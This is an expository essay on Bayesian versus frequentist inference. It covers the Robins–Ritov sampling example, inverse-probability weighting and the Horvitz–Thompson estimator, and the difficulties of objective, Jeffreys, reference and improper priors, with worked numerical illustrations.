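With a million cells and only a hundred observations, a Bayesian can estimate the overall success rate by assuming that the cells share a common rate. But this works only because each cell has the same chance of entering the sample. Surveys and medical studies often give some people a much better chance of being selected than others. The researchers know these chances exactly, because they chose them, and survey statisticians routinely use them. A Bayesian who accepts the likelihood principle seems to have no reason to use them.

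The standard example comes from a 1997 paper by Robins and Ritov, *Toward a curse of dimensionality appropriate (CODA) asymptotic theory for semi-parametric models*. Suppose a health service wants to know what share of a population has had a certain infection. It draws 1,000 people at random and has a detailed medical record for each of them, but the blood test is expensive. A computer program therefore reads each record, calculates a probability from it, and tosses a biased coin with that probability to decide whether to test the person. We write

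- X for a person's record, which might contain 100,000 items, so that no two records are alike;
- π(X) for the probability of testing someone with record X, which is never below some minimum δ;
- R for the result of the toss, which is 1 if the person gets the test and 0 if not;
- Y for the infection, which is 1 or 0 and which we learn only if R is 1;
- θ(X) for the unknown share of people with record X who have had the infection.

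We want the average of θ(X) over the whole population. The coin's bias depends only on the record, so among people with the same record, the infection is equally common in those who get the test and those who don't.

### Why the probabilities drop out

Let p(x) be the known frequency of record x in the population. One person's contribution to the likelihood is then

tested and positive: p(x) × π(x) × θ(x)

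tested and negative: p(x) × π(x) × (1 − θ(x))

not tested: p(x) × (1 − π(x))

The only unknown in the likelihood is θ. The other factors are known numbers, which cancel when the Bayesian rescales the posterior. That leaves θ(x) for each positive test and 1 − θ(x) for each negative one, so people without a test have no effect. If the prior for θ doesn't depend on π, the Bayesian will draw the same conclusion from the same test results whatever π was. Like a stopping rule, the testing probabilities only multiply the likelihood by a constant.

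Robins and Ritov proved that no estimator that ignores π can be uniformly consistent. However large the sample, there is some possible θ for which such an estimator will probably be far from the truth. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), they also showed that no estimator can be uniformly consistent if π is unknown. So a Bayesian who ignores π is no better off than someone who doesn't know it.

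Ritov and colleagues give a short proof, in which a record is just a number between 0 and 1. Divide this range into far more small intervals than there are people, so that almost nobody shares an interval with anyone else. Then cut each interval in half. In one half π is 3/4 and in the other it is 1/4, and which half is which varies at random from one interval to the next. Now compare two possible worlds. In the first, the infection rate is 5/8 everywhere. In the second, the infection rate always equals π, so it averages 1/2. Half of the people get a test in both worlds. The probability that a person gets a test and it is positive is also the same:

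first world: 1/2 × 5/8 = 5/16

second world: 1/2 × (3/4)² + 1/2 × (1/4)² = 5/16

The true rates in these worlds are 5/8 and 1/2, but someone who ignores π can't tell the worlds apart. Using π makes it easy, because in the second world three quarters of the tests are positive where π is 3/4 and one quarter where π is 1/4, while in the first world the share is 5/8 in both groups. A larger sample would put several people in each interval, but other possible worlds have even smaller intervals, which is why the theorem is about uniform consistency.

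### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

Frequentists solve the problem with the estimator that Neyman's farm survey could have used. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator counts each person who tests positive as 1/π(X) people and divides the total by the size of the sample:

estimate = (1/n) × the sum of R × Y / π(X)

For example, someone who had a one in ten chance of a test stands for ten people. The estimator is unbiased, and the proof takes one line. A person with record x gets a positive test with probability π(x) × θ(x) and then contributes 1/π(x), so the average contribution is

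π(x) × θ(x) / π(x) = θ(x)

Averaging this over the population gives the true infection rate. The proof requires no assumptions about θ, which can vary arbitrarily from one record to the next.

Robins and Wasserman (2012), in *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner*, also give a confidence interval that is valid for every θ and every sample size. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. At the 95% level, the interval extends on either side of the estimate by

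√(ln 40 / (2n)) / δ

With 1,000 people, this is about ±0.43 if π may be as low as 0.1, and ±0.09 if π is at least 0.5. A margin of ±0.43 is almost useless for a rate between 0 and 1. But the formula covers the worst case, and the estimate is usually much closer to the truth than that.

### A survey that favours the infected

Suppose the designers of the program wanted to test mainly people who were likely to have had the infection, and they guessed well. In half the population, π and the infection rate are both 0.9. In the other half, both are 0.1. The true overall rate is therefore 0.5. In a typical sample of 1,000 we would see:

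| Group | People | Tests | Positive tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| π = 0.9 | 500 | 450 | 405 |
| π = 0.1 | 500 | 50 | 5 |

Of the 500 tests, 410 are positive, a rate of 0.82. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is

(405/0.9 + 5/0.1) / 1,000 = (450 + 50) / 1,000 = 0.5

Its standard error is 0.027, so the usual large-sample interval is about ±0.05.

The Bayesian's answer depends on the prior. With a separate, independent uniform prior for every record, the estimate is 0.5, but it would be close to 0.5 whatever the tests showed. If the prior instead gives all records a common rate, as in the solution to the million-cell problem, the estimate is 411/502, or 0.82, with a 95% credible interval from 0.78 to 0.85. That estimate is wrong, and more data will narrow the interval without correcting the error.

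A third prior groups the records by π and gives each group its own rate, with a uniform prior on each rate. The estimates are 406/452 for the first group and 6/52 for the second. Their average is 0.507, which approaches 0.5 as the sample grows. If we know that each group makes up half the population, the standard error of this average is 0.022, slightly smaller than the Horvitz–Thompson estimator's.

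Grouping works whatever θ is. Everyone in a group had the same chance of being tested, so those tested are a random sample of that group. A single number for each person is therefore enough to correct for a record with 100,000 items. Bayes' rule allows this prior, because π(x) is a known feature of record x, just as age or blood pressure is. The question is whether a Bayesian has any reason to think that infection depends on π.

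### Should beliefs about the infection depend on π?

The designers of this survey chose π with the infection in mind, which is an obvious reason for the prior for θ to depend on π. Robins and Wasserman reply that the Bayesian should ask the designers what they think about the infection. Once the designers have explained everything they know, learning π should make no further difference. Robins and Wasserman say Robins and Ritov proved this under certain conditions, so a true subjective Bayesian's prior for θ must be independent of π.

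Sometimes the designers know nothing relevant. In an example from Ritov and colleagues, a university surveys its students about their academic interests and uses all its information about them to decide whom to sample. A statistician wants to use the survey to find out how many students are firstborn children. The statistician looks at the list of students, settles on a prior, and then learns each student's chance of selection. It is hard to see why learning these chances should change the prior.

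But a prior that leaves out π is far from neutral. As in the million-cell example, independent uniform priors for a million records imply near certainty about the averages of large groups. If π is high for half of the records and low for the rest, these priors give a 95% probability that the average infection rates of the two halves differ by less than about 0.0012. In the infection survey, the rates differ by 0.8. Adding a common rate to the prior doesn't help. *Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2026) cites Linero's argument that "seemingly innocuous" priors of this kind amount to knowing in advance that there is almost no selection bias.

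Ritov and colleagues show that two unrelated things can easily line up by accident. They picked two pictures at random from the samples that come with a mathematical software package. One showed a simulated jet of fluid in space and the other a human lower spine. They added noise to one picture and tried to estimate a weighted sum of its true pixel values, using the pixels of the other picture as weights. A Bayesian method that treated the pixels as independent draws from a common distribution reduced the noisy picture's mean squared error by about 65%. But when they calculated the weighted sum from the cleaned picture, the typical error was 19.0, compared with 1.04 when they used the noisy pixels directly. The method had pulled every pixel slightly towards the average. These small errors would have cancelled in the sum if the pictures had been random specks, but real pictures have large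 light and dark regions. Here the regions happened to overlap, so the errors accumulated.

Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, gives a medical version. A researcher has data on one patient from every hospital and a second patient from some hospitals, which tend to be in more populous areas. The data don't identify the hospitals. A cautious frequentist compares the two patients within each hospital, so that differences between hospitals cancel out, and ignores hospitals with only one patient. A Bayesian who sees no connection between a hospital's area and its quality has no reason to ignore the single-patient hospitals, and uses them to learn how hospitals vary. If there is in fact a slight connection, it will bias the Bayesian's result.

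### Sims's replies and "frequentist pursuit"

The economist Christopher Sims defended the Bayesian side, pointing out that the likelihood is uninformative only because the example lets θ vary arbitrarily between people with similar records. If people with similar records have similar infection rates, we also learn something from each test about people who weren't tested. Ritov and colleagues agree that a Bayesian can beat the Horvitz–Thompson estimator when θ has a simple enough form.

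But with 100,000 items in a record, hardly anyone is similar to anyone else. Even if we record only whether each item is high or low, 20 items give over a million combinations, and a sample of 1,000 people will miss nearly all of them. This is the "curse of dimensionality" in the title of Robins and Ritov's paper. Robins and Wasserman say that θ would have to be "very, very, very smooth" for the assumption to help, and a prior that strong would introduce a large bias of its own.

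Sims also suggested replacing each person's data with the number Z = RY/π(X) and discarding the rest. Z is 1/π(X) for anyone who tests positive and 0 for everyone else, so its average is the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. A Bayesian model for Z gives nearly the same answer. Robins and Wasserman find it odd for a Bayesian to throw data away. They add that π affects the result only because Sims has made it part of the data.

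A Bayesian can also keep the data and choose a prior that reproduces the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. Ritov and colleagues build one in which the expected infection rate for each record depends on 1/π, through a formula with one unknown number. This prior gives a good estimate of the overall rate, but the same posterior may give a wrong estimate of the rate among people whose π is above some level, however much data we have. This is a serious defect, because a Bayesian is supposed to be able to answer every question from one posterior.

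Robins and Wasserman call this sort of thing "frequentist pursuit". They accept that it works, but ask "why bother?" when the frequentist estimator is available and much simpler. Ritov makes a similar point about Wald's theorem, which shows that Bayes rules can approximate any admissible procedure. In his view, this means only that someone with nothing but Bayesian software could still solve most problems. The priors they would need depend on the question, and he doesn't think those priors could represent anyone's beliefs.

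This criticism seems fair against the prior built on 1/π. It is less convincing against Sims's 2012 proposal to divide the range of π into segments and estimate a separate rate for each. That is essentially the grouping prior from the infection survey. It discards nothing, and anyone who suspected that the designers had tested the most likely cases could sincerely hold it. Harmeling and Toussaint (2007), in *Bayesian Estimators for Robins-Ritov's Problem*, had already derived likelihood-based estimators that take account of π and come very close to Horvitz–Thompson. Robins himself offered a compromise in 2004, in which the Bayesian sees only a summary of each record, based on π.

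### Using π after the posterior

Simpson (2022), in *On that example of Robins and Ritov*, tries to defend the Bayesian without changing the prior. Simpson accepts the theorem but thinks it uses the posterior for the wrong purpose. A posterior describes the parameters given the data. To draw a conclusion about the population from it, we also need to know how the sample was drawn, and Simpson sees no reason why a Bayesian shouldn't use the sampling probabilities π at that stage.

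Simpson divides the population into a large number of groups and gives their averages independent normal priors that have nothing to do with π. The method then has three steps:

1. Calculate the posterior for each group's average.
2. Use these posteriors to imagine new samples, including new coin tosses with the known probabilities, and write the population average as a sum in which each group's count of observed people has a weight of 1/π.
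3. Put the actual counts into this formula in place of the imagined ones.

The result is the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, apart from a factor that Simpson treats as small.

The third step is hard to justify on Bayesian grounds. With the imagined counts, the weights of 1/π exactly offset the chances of observation, and the formula gives the ordinary posterior mean, which has barely moved from the prior. The formula becomes the Horvitz–Thompson estimate only when the actual counts are substituted, and no rule of probability requires that substitution. The leftover factor also isn't always small. For example, it is one half when a group has a single observation and the prior is as precise as that observation.

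Simpson probably wouldn't go to this trouble in practice, has never needed to, and admits that a non-Bayesian solution is far easier to find. In real surveys, Simpson prefers to model how the groups resemble one another. Simpson also claims more broadly that "Non-Bayesian questions do not invite Bayesian answers," but a health service that asks how many people have had an infection probably doesn't consider that question non-Bayesian.

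### Is the guarantee only for people with enemies?

Several readers of *The trouble with Bayes (draft)* argued about the example too. One of them recast it as a story about an island with buried treasure. A company digs at random points and keeps the results secret. We send spies, who see the result of each dig with a known probability that depends on its location. We want to know how much of the island has treasure under it.

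This reader thought it was strange for the frequentist to demand an estimate that works for every possible arrangement of the treasure. If the treasure has nothing to do with the spies, we can ignore how well they see and still do well on average. The frequentist's estimate also has to work if an enemy studied the spies' weaknesses and buried the treasure accordingly. Someone who takes that possibility seriously should have a prior in which the treasure depends on π. The resulting estimate will look frequentist only because it was built to meet a frequentist demand.

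Another reader replied that the problem can arise without an adversary. It comes up constantly in causal inference, and almost any π that varies from place to place will cause it. Frequentists aren't the only ones who want to reach the right answer with a reasonable amount of data. The infection survey supports this reply, because the bias comes from the designers' sensible decision to test the people most likely to have been infected, not from anyone hiding anything.

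The first reader also argued that even a very small prior probability of a connection would be enough, since the data would eventually reveal it. This is true of the infection survey, where one group had 405 positives in 450 tests and the other had 5 in 50. The Bayes factor for separate rates over a common rate is about 10³⁰, so even a Bayesian who had given the connection odds of one in a million would be convinced.

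This is not true of weaker connections. Suppose the infection rates in the two groups are 0.52 and 0.48, with π still 0.9 and 0.1. In a typical sample of 50,000 people, the Bayes factor for separate rates is only about 35, so this Bayesian still assumes a common rate. The resulting estimate is 0.516, give or take 0.006, and the interval misses the true rate of 0.5. The Horvitz–Thompson interval is more than twice as wide, but it is centred on an unbiased estimate. To avoid the error, the Bayesian would have had to give the connection a higher prior probability.

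### Randomized trials

A clinical trial has the same structure as the infection survey. We see how a patient fares with the treatment only if the patient gets it, so "treated" takes the place of "tested". We can estimate the average results with and without treatment this way, then subtract one from the other. In a randomized trial the researchers set each patient's chance of treatment, which may depend on their age or condition, so π is known.

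Researchers who study ordinary medical records have to estimate π. *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021) uses Robins and Ritov's theorem to argue that this is a real disadvantage, even if the records include everything that influenced the doctors' choices. Without knowing π, there may be no estimator that is reliable for every possible truth. In a trial, the known probabilities guarantee an unbiased estimator. A Bayesian who ignores π gives up this advantage and treats the trial like a collection of medical records.

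In 2008, Wasserman made the more general complaint that randomized experiments and other methods that deliberately add randomness "don't really have a place in Bayesian inference" (quoted in Gelman, 2013, *Progress! (on the understanding of the role of randomization in Bayesian inference)*). The grouping prior suggests that this goes too far. It works because the coin tosses make the people with tests a random sample of their group, so a Bayesian who groups by π has a good reason to want the coin tosses.

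When π is unknown, researchers often estimate it from the data and call it the *propensity score*. *On robust Bayesian causal inference* (2025) explains that combining this estimate with a model of the outcome is appealing because the result is consistent if either one is correct. But it reports that some Bayesians find the propensity score an unnatural way to describe how the data arose, and that the score remains difficult to fit into Bayesian inference.

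### How accurate is weighting?

The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is unbiased but can still be poor. Robins and Wasserman acknowledge that it can exceed 1, that it uses nothing in the record except π, and that it can be very imprecise. They recommend improved versions.

Datta and Polson compared it with three alternatives in simulations. The statistician Jaroslav Hájek proposed dividing by the sum of 1/π over everyone who got a test, instead of by the size of the sample. Longhai Li proposed a Bayesian estimate based on a common rate. With a uniform prior for that rate, it is the number of positive tests plus one, divided by the number of tests plus two, which gave 0.82 in the infection survey. J. K. Ghosh suggested putting people with similar values of π together and using the average π of each group. (Datta and Polson applied this idea to Hájek's estimator.)

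In the first set of simulations, each sample contained 100 people drawn from 1,000 types. The values of π were evenly spaced from 0.01 to 0.99, and the success rates were random and unrelated to π. The table shows the typical error of each estimate, measured as the square root of its mean squared error.

| Estimator | Success rates from 0.1 to 0.4 | From 0.35 to 0.65 | From 0.6 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
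| Li | 0.060 | 0.069 | 0.061 |
| Ghosh | 0.080 | 0.093 | 0.080 |
| Hájek | 0.086 | 0.098 | 0.085 |
| Horvitz–Thompson | 0.108 | 0.149 | 0.176 |

Horvitz–Thompson came last every time. One reason is that it counts a success with π = 0.01 as 100 people, as many as were in the whole sample. It did worst when success was common. If every outcome were a success, Hájek's estimate would be exactly 1, but the Horvitz–Thompson estimate would depend on who happened to be tested.

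Li's estimator did best because the simulations satisfied its main assumption, that π and the success rate are unrelated. Datta and Polson show that when the two are related, the estimator's bias approaches the covariance of π and θ divided by the average of π as the sample grows. In the infection survey this is 0.16/0.5, or 0.32, which is the whole difference between 0.82 and the truth.

They then ran simulations in which each success rate was the average of π and a random number. The true overall rate was 0.5, but by their formula Li's estimate would settle at about 0.55. Ghosh's method now had the smallest errors of the four. So grouping by π loses some precision when π and the success rates are unconnected, but it prevents a lasting error when they are connected. That seems worthwhile for someone who doesn't know which situation they are in, whether or not they call the method Bayesian.

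### Basu's elephant

The most famous objection to the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is a story by Basu about a circus. The owner wants to know the total weight of his 50 elephants but would like to weigh only one. He plans to weigh Sambo, an elephant of average size, and multiply by 50. If Sambo weighs 4 tonnes, the estimate will be 200 tonnes.

The circus statistician is appalled, because this isn't a random sample. The owner and the statistician compromise by giving Sambo a 99% chance of selection and each of the other 49 elephants a chance of 1 in 4,900. (Datta and Polson's retelling gives each of the others a chance of 1 in 100, but those chances would add up to more than one.) The draw selects Sambo. The owner is ready to multiply Sambo's weight by 50, but the Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides it by 0.99, which gives an estimate of 4.04 tonnes for the whole herd. If the draw had selected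 Jumbo, the biggest elephant at 6 tonnes, the estimate would have been 6 × 4,900, or 29,400 tonnes.

The estimator is still unbiased. If the elephants weigh 200 tonnes in total, its long-run average over repeated draws is 200 tonnes, but no single draw gives an estimate close to that. As with Berger's procedure that was right 75% of the time, a guarantee about all the samples we might have drawn can be useless for the one we have.

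A frequentist can answer that the statistician chose a terrible design. The selection probabilities were unrelated to the elephants' weights, and 1 in 4,900 is so small that Hoeffding's inequality would give no useful bound either. Robins and Wasserman exclude such cases by requiring π to stay above a minimum.

Hájek's answer was to use what the owner already knows. Suppose the herd weighed 190 tonnes in total a few years ago, when Sambo weighed 3.8. Hájek's estimator multiplies the old total by the ratio of Sambo's present weight to his old one, giving 190 × 4/3.8 = 200 tonnes. With only one elephant in the sample, the selection probability cancels, so the absurd sampling weights don't affect the estimate. If Jumbo had grown from 5.7 tonnes to 6, selecting Jumbo would also have given 200 tonnes. The method assumes that the elephants grew in roughly the same proportion, which is the sort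 of assumption a Bayesian would put in a prior.

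## Can a prior express ignorance?

The circus owner could base a prior on old records of his elephants' weights. But often the analyst has no such records, or wants a conclusion that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Objective Bayesians then look for a prior that expresses ignorance. Laplace used a uniform prior, and *Counterexamples that helped to shape the objective Bayesian philosophy* (Berger, 2025) says this remained the standard method of statistical analysis until about 1930.

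### A cube's side and its volume

The uniform prior rests on the principle of indifference. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and that is all we know. If we treat all lengths as equally likely, the probability that a cube's side is shorter than 1 cm is 1/2. But the same cubes have volumes of up to 8 cubic centimetres. If we treat all volumes as equally likely, the probability that a cube's volume is below 1 cubic centimetre is 1/8. A cube has a side shorter than 1 cm exactly when its volume is below 1 cubic centimetre, so the principle assigns two different probabilities to the same event.

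In 1888 Joseph Bertrand asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if we randomly pick the chord's endpoints, 1/2 if we pick its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that indifference is compatible with any answer from 0 to 1. Jaynes thought we should also be indifferent to whatever the question leaves open, such as the circle's size and position, and that this left 1/2 as the only answer. But *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) derives all three of Bertrand's answers from the same symmetries.

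Nineteenth-century statisticians had this problem with ordinary measurements. Some described the spread of the errors by the standard deviation σ, others by σ², log σ or 1/σ², and a uniform prior for one is not uniform for the others. Suppose we weigh an object five times, get a sample standard deviation of 1 gram, and use a flat prior for the true weight. The 95% interval for the weight then depends on which measure of spread has the uniform prior:

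| Uniform prior for | Interval extends each way (grams) |
|---|---|
| σ² | 2.7 |
| σ | 1.6 |
| log σ | 1.2 |
| 1/σ² | 0.9 |

Only the prior for log σ gives an interval with 95% coverage.

### The Jeffreys prior

Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives the same answer on every scale. It uses the *Fisher information*, which measures how much an observation can be expected to tell us about θ. It is the average curvature of the log-likelihood:

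I(θ) = −E[d² log p(x | θ) / dθ²]

The *Jeffreys prior* is proportional to √I(θ), where I(θ) is the Fisher information. Switching from θ to another scale φ multiplies the information by (dθ/dφ)², so it multiplies the square root by |dθ/dφ|. A probability density has to change by this same factor to describe the same beliefs on the new scale.

For a single cup of tea, I(θ) = 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so the Jeffreys prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2). After 9 right answers out of 12, the posterior mean is 9.5/13, or 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the uniform prior. (This is the default prior for coins on which most of de Heide and Grünwald's Bayesians refused to bet.)

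The prior this rule gives depends on the experiment, however. If the experimenter had planned to continue until the third mistake, the Jeffreys prior would be proportional to θ^(−1/2) × (1 − θ)^(−1), and the posterior mean would be 9.5/12.5, or 0.76. The Jeffreys prior is therefore one of the default priors that violate the likelihood principle. The rule doesn't settle the question about the cubes either. If we measure the side with a ruler whose errors are the same size for every cube, the Jeffreys prior is uniform over lengths. If we measure the volume by dropping the cube in water, again with constant errors, the prior is uniform over volumes. It seems odd for a prior that is meant to express ignorance about a cube to depend on how we measure it.

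### Too many unknowns

Berger, an objective Bayesian, considers the Jeffreys prior excellent for a single unknown but knows of no problem with several unknowns where it is the best choice. Jeffreys himself disliked its results with several unknowns.

Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott published a simple test case in 1948. Suppose a laboratory weighs 1,000 different objects twice each on the same scale, and wants to know the variance of the scale's errors, which is really 4. The two readings of each object differ only because of these errors. If S² is the sum of the squared deviations of all the readings from their pair's average, then S² is about 1,000 × 4, or 4,000. With the Jeffreys prior for m pairs, the posterior mean of the variance is

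S² / (2m − 2) = 4,000 / 1,998 = 2.0

This is half the true value, and the 95% credible interval runs only from about 1.9 to 2.1. More objects would make the interval narrower without moving it towards 4. The prior causes the error because it is proportional to 1/σ^(m+2), which puts more weight on small variances with every additional object. With 1,000 objects, its density at a variance of 2 is about 10¹⁵¹ times its density at 4. A prior that stays proportional to 1/σ² as objects are added gives S²/(m − 2), or 4.0.

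Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, give another example. Suppose there are 1,000 categories, such as species of beetle, and we have three observations, two from one category and one from another. Using the Jeffreys prior is equivalent to having already seen half an observation in every category. The category with two observations gets a probability of 2.5/503, or about 0.5%, and the 998 empty categories together get 99.2%. A uniform prior is worse, because it adds a whole observation to each category.

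Berger and colleagues recommend adding only 1/1,000 of an observation to each. The two categories then get probabilities of 0.50 and 0.25, which look much more sensible. But this prior isn't neutral either. Before any data, it implies a 50% chance that the first two beetles will belong to the same species, compared with 0.3% under the Jeffreys prior. A biologist who knew nothing about the beetles would have no reason to believe either figure.

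Flat priors can also give a bad answer in combination, even when each one looks harmless. In an example from Charles Stein, we measure p unknown quantities, each with a standard error of 1, and want to know the sum of their squares. Suppose a company tests 100 sleeping pills that have no effect, so the true sum is 0. Measurement error adds 1, on average, to the square of each result, so the squared results add up to about 100. With a flat prior on each effect, the posterior is centred on the measured result with a variance of 1, which adds another 1 to the expected square. The posterior mean of the sum is therefore about 200, and in general it is too high by 2p on average. The 95% credible interval runs from roughly 150 to 250, far above the true value of 0.

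The flat prior gives good intervals for each pill separately, but the 100 flat priors together strongly favour large effects, much as independent uniform priors for a million cells implied near certainty about their average. Berger and colleagues point out that very wide normal priors give almost the same result. A better prior would give the effects a common unknown spread, which the data would show to be small.

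Stein and Willard James found a related problem in 1961. With flat priors, the Bayesian estimate of each effect is the measured result. If there are at least three effects, an estimator that shrinks all the results towards zero has a smaller expected total squared error whatever the true effects are, so the flat-prior estimate is inadmissible. For the 100 useless pills, the expected error falls from 100 to 2. Berger adds a puzzle that he considers unresolved, in which a company asks its statistician to estimate the reliability of a production process, the health of its employees and the financial return of one department. Shrinking the three estimates together would reduce the expected total error, even though the three quantities seem unrelated.

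### A different prior for every question

José Bernardo's *reference priors* are the most developed answer to these failures. *The formal definition of reference priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2009) treats a prior as expressing little information if we can still learn a lot from the data. It measures how much we can learn by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prior and the posterior. The reference prior is the one that makes this missing information largest as the experiment is repeated more and more times. Like the Jeffreys prior, it gives the same answer on every scale, and in ordinary problems with one unknown the two are the same.

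With several unknowns, the analyst has to name the quantity of interest and then deal with the unknowns one at a time. This solves the Neyman–Scott problem, but two questions about the same data can then require different priors. For the beetles, the reference prior for any one species gives a posterior mean of (x + 1/2)/(n + 1), where x is the number of observations from that species and n is the total. The resulting probabilities are 0.625 for the species with two observations, 0.375 for the species with one, and 0.125 for each of the 998 others, which add up to almost 126 instead of 1.

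A bookmaker could make a guaranteed profit from someone who used all the separate priors to set betting prices for the next beetle. Nobody would do that, and Berger and colleagues looked for a single overall prior partly because the separate ones are inconsistent with each other. They defend the separate priors by their results, such as good coverage. This defence is reasonable but frequentist, and it gives up the coherence that was supposed to be the reason for using a prior.

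The search for default priors has also stalled in variable selection. *Objective Model Prior Probabilities in Variable Selection* (2026) compares eight ways of assigning prior probabilities to regression models with different sets of variables and recommends none of them for general use.

### Two Bayesians and two light bulbs

Many default priors are improper, meaning their total mass is infinite. Mervyn Stone and Philip Dawid showed in 1972 that such priors can lead to a contradiction, now known as the *marginalization paradox*. Lindqvist and Taraldsen (2017), in *On the proper treatment of improper distributions*, analyse a version that we can illustrate with light bulbs.

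One brand of bulb fails at an unknown rate φ, and another at θ times that rate. Suppose θ is either 1 or 4, each with prior probability 1/2, and φ has a flat prior over all positive numbers. We test one bulb of each brand, and they last equally long. Ann sees the two lifetimes, while Ben learns only their ratio z, which is 1.

Ann's calculation gives each value of θ a probability proportional to θ/(θ + z)³, so only the ratio of the lifetimes matters. She compares 1/8 with 4/125, and gives θ = 1 a probability of 80%. Ben notices that the distribution of the ratio depends only on θ, so he can ignore φ. His probabilities are proportional to θ/(θ + z)². He compares 1/4 with 4/25, and gives θ = 1 a probability of 61%.

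Ben knows that Ann would answer 80% whatever the lifetimes were, as long as they were equal, yet his own answer is 61%. This couldn't happen with proper priors, because Ben's probability would have to be the average of the probabilities Ann might reach.

Jaynes wrote that the paradox "seemed to threaten the consistency of all probability theory", and argued about it for years with Dawid, Stone and their colleague James Zidek. Wallstrom points out in *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law* (2007) that both sides agreed that an improper prior makes sense only as a limit of proper ones, but disagreed about what kind of limit.

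If the prior for φ is uniform from 0 to 500 failures a year, Ann's answer is still 80% when both bulbs last a year, but it falls to about 41% when they last nine hours. Such short lifetimes are common under this prior, because most of the rates it allows are very high. Averaged over the lifetimes the prior makes likely, her answer is 61%, the same as Ben's. Raising the upper limit to 500,000 failures a year brings her answer for the nine-hour bulbs back to 80%, but most bulbs would then last only minutes, and the average stays at 61%. So 80% is the limit for any fixed pair of lifetimes, but it is never a good approximation for the lifetimes the proper prior makes likely.

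Wallstrom therefore prefers *probability limits*, in which the approximation must be good on average over the expected data. These limits remove the contradiction, but they seem to exist only in fairly simple problems, such as estimating a location or a scale. He concludes that the paradox "remains a serious challenge to objective Bayes".

A prior proportional to 1/φ, the usual default for a rate, makes both answers 61%. Lindqvist and Taraldsen regard this as a coincidence. With any improper prior for φ, every range of ratios has infinite mass, so in their theory there is no such thing as the probability of θ given only the ratio. (Conditioning on an exact value of a continuous quantity is a delicate matter even with proper priors.)

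### When is an improper prior a good approximation?

Berger defends improper priors on practical grounds. Real quantities have limits, but we often don't know what they are. If every sufficiently wide range gives nearly the same posterior as an infinite one, we may as well use the infinite one. He cites a theorem that, for any fixed data, the posteriors from wider and wider ranges converge on the posterior from the improper prior, provided that this posterior is proper.

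The theorem comes from the 2009 article by Berger and colleagues, who warn there that this kind of convergence isn't always enough. Their example goes back to Donald Fraser, Georges Monette and Kai Ng. Someone chooses a positive whole number θ and announces, with equal probability, 2θ, 2θ + 1 or half of θ (rounded down). If we hear 10, then θ must be 5, 20 or 21. With a flat prior over all positive whole numbers, each has a probability of 1/3, so θ is 20 or 21 with a probability of 2/3. But θ is one of the two larger candidates only if the announcer halved it, which happens a third of the time. So whatever θ is, a Bayesian who always bets on the two larger candidates will be right only a third of the time, despite claiming a probability of 2/3.

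Limiting θ to numbers up to 1,000 shows what has gone wrong. The posterior after hearing 10 is the same as before, but about half the announcements are now above 500, and after any of these θ must be the smaller candidate. Averaged over all announcements, the larger candidates have a probability of 1/3, as they should. Raising the limit to a billion only moves the problem to larger numbers.

Berger and colleagues therefore call an improper prior *permissible* only if the approximation is good on average over the data, which is close to Wallstrom's requirement. In this example a prior proportional to 1/θ is permissible, and after hearing 10 it gives a probability of 0.33 to 20 or 21. *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors* (Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié, 2026) proves that a permissible prior cannot produce a contradiction as severe as the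 one with the flat prior. It also disproves Berger and colleagues' conjecture that it doesn't matter how we widen the range. For one prior, the approximation succeeds if the range grows much faster on the left than on the right, but fails if it grows equally on both sides.

Using a very wide proper prior instead of an improper one doesn't avoid these problems, and it can hide them. Suppose we weigh two objects together and get a total of 10, with an error of about 1. If we give each weight a flat prior (and allow negative weights), the posterior for the first object is improper, as it should be, because the total can't separate the two weights. With normal priors centred on zero and a standard deviation of 1,000, we get an apparently sound answer of 5, give or take 707, but the 707 comes entirely from the 1,000. Berger and colleagues think the flat prior is safer here, because computer simulations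 usually fail to converge when the posterior is improper. But Lindqvist and Taraldsen cite an example in which the simulations looked reasonable.

### A hundred million trials

Testing a hypothesis is harder still, because the width of the prior can determine which side wins. Berger knows of only one real experiment where this led to opposite conclusions. In the 1980s Robert Jahn and colleagues asked people to influence a machine by thought alone. The machine produced 0s and 1s at random, and each should have come up half the time. In 104,490,000 trials there were 52,263,471 ones, a share of 0.50018. (Berger's article prints 0.5000177, which has one zero too many.)

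The excess over one half is tiny, but it is 3.6 standard errors, so the p-value is 0.0003. To a frequentist this is strong evidence against chance. The astronomer William Jefferys analysed the same data with a prior probability of 1/2 for no effect and a uniform prior for the share of ones if there was an effect. The Bayes factor is about 12 in favour of no effect, so the posterior probability of no effect is 0.92.

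This conflict is the *Jeffreys–Lindley paradox*. It arises because the uniform prior spreads its probability over every share from 0 to 1, while the data rule out all but a narrow part of that range. Chance explains a share of 0.50018 rather badly, but most of the alternatives explain it far worse. The part that remains gets narrower as the experiment gets larger. With 10,000 trials and the same p-value of 0.0003, the share would have been 0.518 and the Bayes factor about 9 in favour of an effect. The Bayes factor favours an effect only if the excess is more than 2.0 standard errors after 100 trials, or more than 4.2 after 104 million. *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (2026) treats this rising threshold as a natural feature of Bayesian tests and says that the paradox is "not a deficiency of either framework".

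That seems too generous to the uniform prior. As Berger says, if people could change the share to 0.9 by thinking about it, somebody would have noticed. He tries uniform priors that extend a distance r on either side of one half:

| r | Posterior probability of no effect |
|---|---|
| 0.00011 | 0.050 |
| 0.00024 | 0.0063 |
| 0.0020 | 0.050 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 |

So the same data can be strong evidence for psychokinesis or against it, depending on how large an effect we expected. Berger replies that we have to choose r before seeing the data, and few people would have chosen a value between 0.00011 and 0.0020.

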